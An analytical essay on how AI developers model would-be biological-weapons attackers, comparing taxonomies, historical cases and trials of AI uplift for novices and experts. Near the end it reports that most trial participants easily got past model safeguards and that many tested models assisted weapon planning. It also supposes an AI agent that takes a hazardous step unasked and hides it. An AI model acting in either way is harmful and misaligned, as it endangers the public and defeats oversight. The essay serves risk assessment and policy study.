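Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes. Part of the inspiration is a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organization, about who might steal a model's weights. RAND used five tiers:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. leading state-level hacking institutions on a standard operation
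5. the very best such institutions on an operation they treat as a top priority

Each RAND tier combines people, knowledge, equipment, money and time. The second, for example, is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Someone who could misuse a model for biology may be unable to steal it. Google DeepMind says in its policy that the actors likely to gain the most help with these weapons are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat at the third tier.

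Packages like these work badly for attackers with uneven capabilities, such as those with a lot of knowledge but no money. Zhang therefore grades each element separately. In choosing the attributes, Zhang draws on the RAND report, another RAND study of AI agents' biological capabilities, a 2001 analysis of how to deter the use of weapons of mass destruction, and the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's model of the stages of a cyberattack.

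| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | types prompts into existing products | makes breakthroughs in the field | a standard vocabulary for sharing information about cyber threats |
| Prior domain knowledge | none that is relevant | intuitive mastery | research on skill and tacit knowledge, including Ouagrham-Gormley's |
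| Organizational capacity | one person or a tiny cluster | an institution of 100 or more | a study of 254 cases of terrorist organization |
| Operational infrastructure | publicly available resources | large, permanent facilities | a cybersecurity model that separates owned from borrowed equipment |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000 | over $10 million | the costs of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, plus individual cases |
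| Time horizon | under a day | over six months | planning times in 272 American terrorism cases, plus data on cyber intrusions |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five dimensions have five each, which gives 12,500 possible combinations. That is too many to use as categories, as people do with Koblentz's eight cells. The scheme works more like a form, in which a blank field shows that the person completing it has not considered a factor such as money or time. Zhang wants companies to fill it in before they test a model, for the same reason that medical researchers register a trial before they know the result.

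The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. Nearly all of the 40 European plots cost less than $50,000, so they provide little evidence about rich attackers. Zhang calls the top financial tier preliminary. The two sources for time measure different things, since the terrorism data cover planning before an attack and the cyber data cover how long intruders go unnoticed in a system. Few of these cases can have involved biology.

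The tiers are also harder to apply than they look. One of Zhang's two worked profiles is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who has little experience of AI beyond consumer products. Zhang assigns this person the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, although the description seems to fit the lowest tier. The other profile, a small criminal group with "intermediate" AI skills, gets the third tier, although "Intermediate" is Zhang's name for the second. A difference of one tier may not matter much, but the scheme is meant to let different organizations describe the same person in the same way.

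Zhang deliberately left motive out of the attributes, which cover only capacities that would help someone do harm with AI, not identity or affiliation. Zhang took the tiers of sophistication from a cyber vocabulary that also has a field for the type of actor, with entries such as "criminal" and "terrorist". Zhang did not adopt that field, which is about as close as any of these sources comes to Koblentz's rows.

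### Classifying Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo

Applying the schemes to the same people makes the differences easier to see. Koblentz discusses both Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo under terrorism. The other placements below are illustrations based on rough judgments from the published facts, and those for Ivins assume that the FBI was right about him. The middle scheme is Ouagrham-Gormley's, as Zhang summarizes it. In that scheme, a novice has a general education, a sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of weapons development, and an expert has both the knowledge and the experience.

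| Scheme | Ivins | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|
| Koblentz's table | cell 3a | cell 3a |
| Novice, sub-expert or expert | expert | sub-expert |
| Zhang: technical sophistication (with AI) | not applicable | not applicable |
| Zhang: prior domain knowledge | 4 or 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Zhang: organizational capacity | 1 of 5 | 4 or 5 of 5 |
| Zhang: operational infrastructure | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Zhang: financial capacity | 1 or 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
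| Zhang: time horizon | unclear | 5 of 5 |

Koblentz's table puts Ivins, a lone government scientist, in the same cell as a wealthy cult. That grouping is reasonable for identifying what kind of threat a government faces, but it doesn't help explain why the scientist's attack worked and the cult's program failed. The table also records a political purpose, which neither of the other schemes includes, though it is doubtful that Ivins had one.

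The scale from novice to expert fits the outcome best, but its classifications depend on how people define an expert. Sandbrink describes Aum's lead biological scientist, Seiichi Endo, as a PhD virologist, which would make him an expert under Microsoft's wording. Yet by Sandbrink's account, Endo misunderstood something basic about one of the agents the cult was trying to make, and he could not get a laboratory procedure to work even with written protocols. His doctorate in a related field evidently did not give him the skills he needed. Zhang's tiers capture this difference better because they separate people who can plan an approach, in the third tier, from people who can carry it out and solve problems on their own, in the fourth.

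Aum rates far higher on Zhang's other attributes. Zhang estimates that its chemical weapons program cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, which is a sign of the cult's means even though the money wasn't spent on biology. With biological weapons, Aum was not much more dangerous than the other attacker, although adding up the tiers would suggest that it was. Zhang doesn't recommend adding them up and says that the combination of attributes matters. But the scheme has no rule for identifying which attribute limits an attacker, and in Aum's case it seems to have been knowledge.

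The infrastructure scores are also odd, because Ivins gets a lower tier than Aum even though his employer's laboratory was one of the best places in the world for this work. Zhang ranks equipment that an attacker controls above equipment that an employer could take away. Unlike Koblentz's table, the score does record that Ivins depended on an institution.

The schemes also lead to different answers about what AI might have changed. Sandbrink thinks Endo might have succeeded with an AI assistant that gave him tailored instructions and helped him troubleshoot, but grants that Aum had other reasons for failing. Ivins already had the knowledge, so a model that explained the basics would have added little. But he reportedly still struggled to produce the material, and an expert who is close to succeeding may need only a little help.

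Transformer mentions the typical American mass shooter, who acts alone and has no particular expertise or access to resources. Neither Ivins nor the people in charge of Aum's biological work closely fit that description. These two cases therefore provide little evidence about beginners, and a company that tests its model only with beginners would learn little about how the model might help someone like Endo.

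## What the comparison leaves out and where it fails

Koblentz's eight cells make a convenient checklist for AI developers. The table below compares them with company descriptions, collected by Zhang, of people who might misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Absent" means that none of these descriptions includes such an actor, though a company may have considered the threat elsewhere.

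| Cell | Coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1: biological warfare against other states | implied | Anthropic's "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" could include a state |
| 2: biological warfare against individuals and opposition groups | absent | no company describes a government that attacks its opponents |
| 3a: biological terrorism | covered | OpenAI names terrorists, and other companies describe individuals and small groups who could be terrorists |
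| 3b: dual-use research | implied | the policies treat the model itself as the dual-use product |
| 4a: biocrimes | implied | Anthropic's "individual users" could include a poisoner, but the policies are mainly about mass casualties |
| 4b: laboratory accidents | absent | the descriptions cover only deliberate misuse |
| 5 and 6: natural disease | outside the policies' purpose | there is no misuser to describe |

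### State attacks, crime and accidents

Cell 2 is the most surprising gap, because Koblentz thought attacks on internal opponents were the most common kind of biological warfare. His cases include Rhodesia's attacks on rebels in the late 1970s and South Africa's attacks on rebels and anti-apartheid activists in the 1980s. He wanted researchers to study how a government's fear for its survival affects whether it uses biological weapons. AI companies probably overlook these attacks because an assassination kills one person and their policies cover attacks that kill thousands.

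The history of the poison ricin suggests that the kind of attacker matters a lot. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that an Eastern Bloc intelligence service almost certainly used it to kill the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978. He also describes three jihadist suspects, in Britain, Germany and India, who tried to make ricin or had the raw material for it. None of them used it as a weapon. Safeguards designed to stop people like these three would have made little difference to an intelligence service. And if a company limits a powerful model to verified institutions, a state laboratory that secretly works for the security services might well qualify for access.

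Leaving out wars between states (cell 1) is easier to defend. A government with its own scientists and factories may gain little from a chatbot, and an AI company can do little to change what that government wants. This reasoning is weaker for a poorer state with only a few specialists, which may be why Anthropic mentioned "moderately-resourced" state programs in February 2026.

Most biological crimes (cell 4a) are murders or extortion, which cause too little harm to reach a threshold meant for catastrophes. A company's usage policy may still cover them. Accidents (cell 4b) are a more serious omission. A beginner who attempts harder laboratory work because a model makes it seem manageable could accidentally endanger the neighbors, and a description of malicious actors would not include that person.

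Koblentz's category of dual-use research (cell 3b) covers scientists who do legitimate work that somebody else could misuse, a description that also fits AI developers. On that reading, the company belongs in cell 3b, and its frontier safety policy is a kind of research oversight.

The comparison also shows that Koblentz's taxonomy has no good category for a loner who wants to kill as many people as possible for no political reason. Someone who released a contagious disease out of hatred for everybody would have a personal motive, like Koblentz's criminals, but would endanger whole states, like his terrorists.

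### The lone pandemic attacker

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work concentrates too much on one such figure, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Nelson works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

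Hersman and Nelson add that a test for pandemic viruses is a poor substitute for tests on chemical or noncontagious biological weapons, because making those involves different steps. Some companies publish results on pandemics but not on chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson also worry about missing early signs, since somebody who uses AI for a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly argues that focusing on mass destruction draws attention away from more likely attacks. Its examples include the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, which the police called the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

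The criticism only partly applies to the written policies, since Meta refers to "small cells" and Anthropic to "expert-backed teams". It applies more to the experiments, because the two largest studies of how much AI helps beginners with biology both tested people individually. A group can divide the work among specialists, so a study of individuals gives little idea of how much a model would help a group.

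One reply is that a developer should worry most about the people its model helps most. Google DeepMind expects those to be actors with low to medium resources. There are also far more beginners than experts. If one adult in a million wanted to kill huge numbers of people, a country with 250 million adults would have about 250 such people, while a profession of 100,000 biologists would probably have none.

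This calculation assumes that the wish to kill is equally common in both groups, and there is little evidence either way. The two best-known cases, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo, both involved trained biologists. Another error in the reply is to equate how much a model helps someone with how dangerous that person becomes. A beginner might improve enormously and still fail, while an expert who was nearly able to make a weapon might need only a little help. If so, experts would become dangerous first, and a company that tested only beginners would detect the danger late.

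Bergen cites a study of 335 terrorists in which the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had attended university. That fits Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" quite well, though engineers don't usually know how to work in a biology laboratory.

### When AI changes what a class of people can do

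Classes of actors are useful when the people in each class have similar abilities and those abilities change slowly. In 2010 Koblentz could say that states were able to cause mass casualties and criminals were not, and expect this to still be true a year later. An AI model can change a person's abilities in an afternoon, and more for some tasks than for others.

The largest trial of this in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no clear benefit. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks modeled on a procedure for making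 viruses. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial can't show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

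Other results modestly favored AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So a large benefit is unlikely, at least for beginners using those models, but a moderate one is quite possible.

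Sandbrink had expected AI to help more with undocumented and specialist knowledge than with physical skill. The trial doesn't fit this very well. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which takes careful handling, while the models often gave wrong answers on a task that depended on analyzing DNA sequences. Growing cells was also easier than the researchers expected, and 55 percent of the people without AI managed it with no teacher. This counts somewhat against Vogel's view that such skills are hard to acquire outside a scientific community. But hardly anyone completed all the core tasks, and the researchers had supplied the laboratory and the materials.

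Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Both forecasts were too high, and the large benefit they predicted from AI didn't appear. This is a reason to be careful with any threat model that relies on expert opinion about what a novice could do.

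*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite for work on a computer. (The first author is Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, not the James Zhang who surveyed the policies.) Novices attempted eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI. The models were again from mid-2025.

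The study had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing language models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had. A few participants found some of the questions online. But the effect is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

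About 90 percent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to Bergen, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism reported in July 2026 that a third of the 27 models it tested gave real assistance with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack. Getting past safeguards may therefore take less skill than the policies assume.

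A novice with a mid-2025 model could thus answer questions as well as an expert while still having a novice's laboratory skills, and no single tier describes that combination. James Zhang's scheme avoids part of this problem by grading what people know before AI helps them. That gives a fixed starting point, but a company still has to measure the change AI makes separately for each kind of task. Koblentz's table is less affected because it doesn't record capability. A terrorist who learns biology from a chatbot stays in cell 3a, and only Koblentz's judgment of what terrorists can do becomes outdated.

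### The shortage of evidence about experts

Trials with experts are much rarer, and none seems to have tested experts in a physical laboratory. In 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its Claude Mythos Preview model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill the gaps between disciplines. That would be useful to someone like Endo, Aum's virologist, but hard to study, because experts can differ from each other far more than beginners do.

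Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still in the laboratory. One of the trial's authors says, in lessons published by METR (2026), that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. When Chan and colleagues cited these two studies of novices in September 2026, the models in them were more than a year old. Newer models may help novices more, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case.

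Companies still have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

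The tiers of actors affect these decisions directly. Anthropic's higher threshold mainly concerns teams with expert support, so the judgment about Mythos 5.2 depends largely on how much a model helps experts, the group that researchers have studied least. The judgment may well be right, but it is harder to check because there is less public evidence about experts than about beginners.

### Motive and the effect of warnings

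Neither study can show whether anyone wants to carry out an attack. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study, incentives quite unlike a terrorist's motives. Few of the policies address motive. Neglecting motive is the second of the three flaws Koblentz found in assessments of dual-use research, and AI companies have largely repeated it.

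Bergen's history suggests that motive still matters. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That is about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed, although Ivins was a leading specialist. Someone who wants to kill many people has simpler methods, and most terrorists have preferred them. But terrorists do adopt new tools once these are easy and reliable. In a study Bergen cites, 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram described how the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction.

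Threat models can also influence motives once companies publish them. Koblentz takes this argument from Milton Leitenberg, who thought the Clinton administration's warnings about bioterrorism in the late 1990s were a self-fulfilling prophecy. Officials kept implying that such weapons were desirable and easy to get. Leitenberg's main evidence was al-Zawahiri's memo on how al-Qaida came to notice biological weapons. Koblentz adds that people in the United States made 172 false anthrax threats between January 1998 and April 2000, about a third of them against abortion clinics. The hoaxes suggest that people had noticed the warnings, but they don't prove that the warnings caused the hoaxes.

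Al-Qaida became interested in biological weapons but failed to hurt anybody with one, so the warnings did limited damage. The same warnings could do more damage if AI made biological attacks easier.

Today the warnings often come from AI companies. Bergen reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly in June 2026 that some systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Bergen finds this more believable than the old hype because it comes from industry leaders rather than politicians. That judgment seems too generous, since a company may benefit if people think its product is powerful. The claim is probably true, but it is about answering questions, and the laboratory trial shows that success at this can be weak evidence of the ability to make something.

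Keeping threat models secret isn't a good solution either, because outsiders then can't check them. Before publishing their trial, Hong and colleagues had experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of releasing it. Companies could have detailed descriptions of attackers reviewed in the same way, and publish enough to show which attackers they tested for without explaining what those attackers still lack.

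### An AI agent with no malicious user

All the schemes in the previous section assume that a person wants to do harm and an AI model helps. But an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, could also take a dangerous step that nobody asked for. For example, a drug company's agent could order work from an outside laboratory and create a hazard in the process, even though the company meant no harm and the scientists might not have known what the agent was doing.

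Koblentz's table has no row for this case. The nearest cell is 4b, for laboratory accidents, which would be reasonable if the agent had made a mistake that a supervisor should have caught. It fits less well if the agent had deliberately hidden what it was doing. Zhang's six attributes don't help, because they describe the capacities of people who use AI to cause harm.

Adding a fourth row for AI systems would be a fairly small change, since Koblentz already includes one source that has no motive, nature. But most of his remedies for human sources, such as deterring states with the threat of retaliation and screening laboratory staff with background checks, would not apply to AI systems. The closest equivalents are probably limiting what a system can do without permission and monitoring it closely.

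### The danger of borrowed frameworks

Koblentz's example of "biosurety" shows what can go wrong when people borrow a framework from another field. The US military's staff reliability checks make sense for biological research as well as for nuclear weapons, but exact accounting works badly for microbes because they reproduce.

The weights of an AI model are more like microbes in this respect. Anyone who has a copy can make another, so knowing where the original is gives little information about who else has one. Someone who modeled AI safeguards on those for nuclear weapons could get the advice on staff right but repeat the military's mistake.

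David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that biological risk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk. Diseases attack bodies, which change slowly and which doctors have studied for centuries. AI could also do harm through computer networks, economies and political systems, whose weaknesses people understand much less well. Governments also have long experience of fighting outbreaks, while most measures against AI risks are new.

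One reader replied that cybersecurity might be a better comparison for biosecurity, at least where dangerous information such as DNA sequences is stored on computers. Manheim agreed about those cases and added that stealing model weights is partly a cybersecurity problem too. But Manheim doubted the comparison works more generally, and had heard that computer security specialists often dislike comparisons between computer viruses and biological ones.

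Manheim's objection is weak against using Koblentz's table for people who make biological weapons with AI, because the harm is still disease and the possible attackers are much the same. It is stronger against adding a fourth row for AI agents that escape human control. Such an agent could cause many kinds of harm, and a table of biological threats would record only disease.
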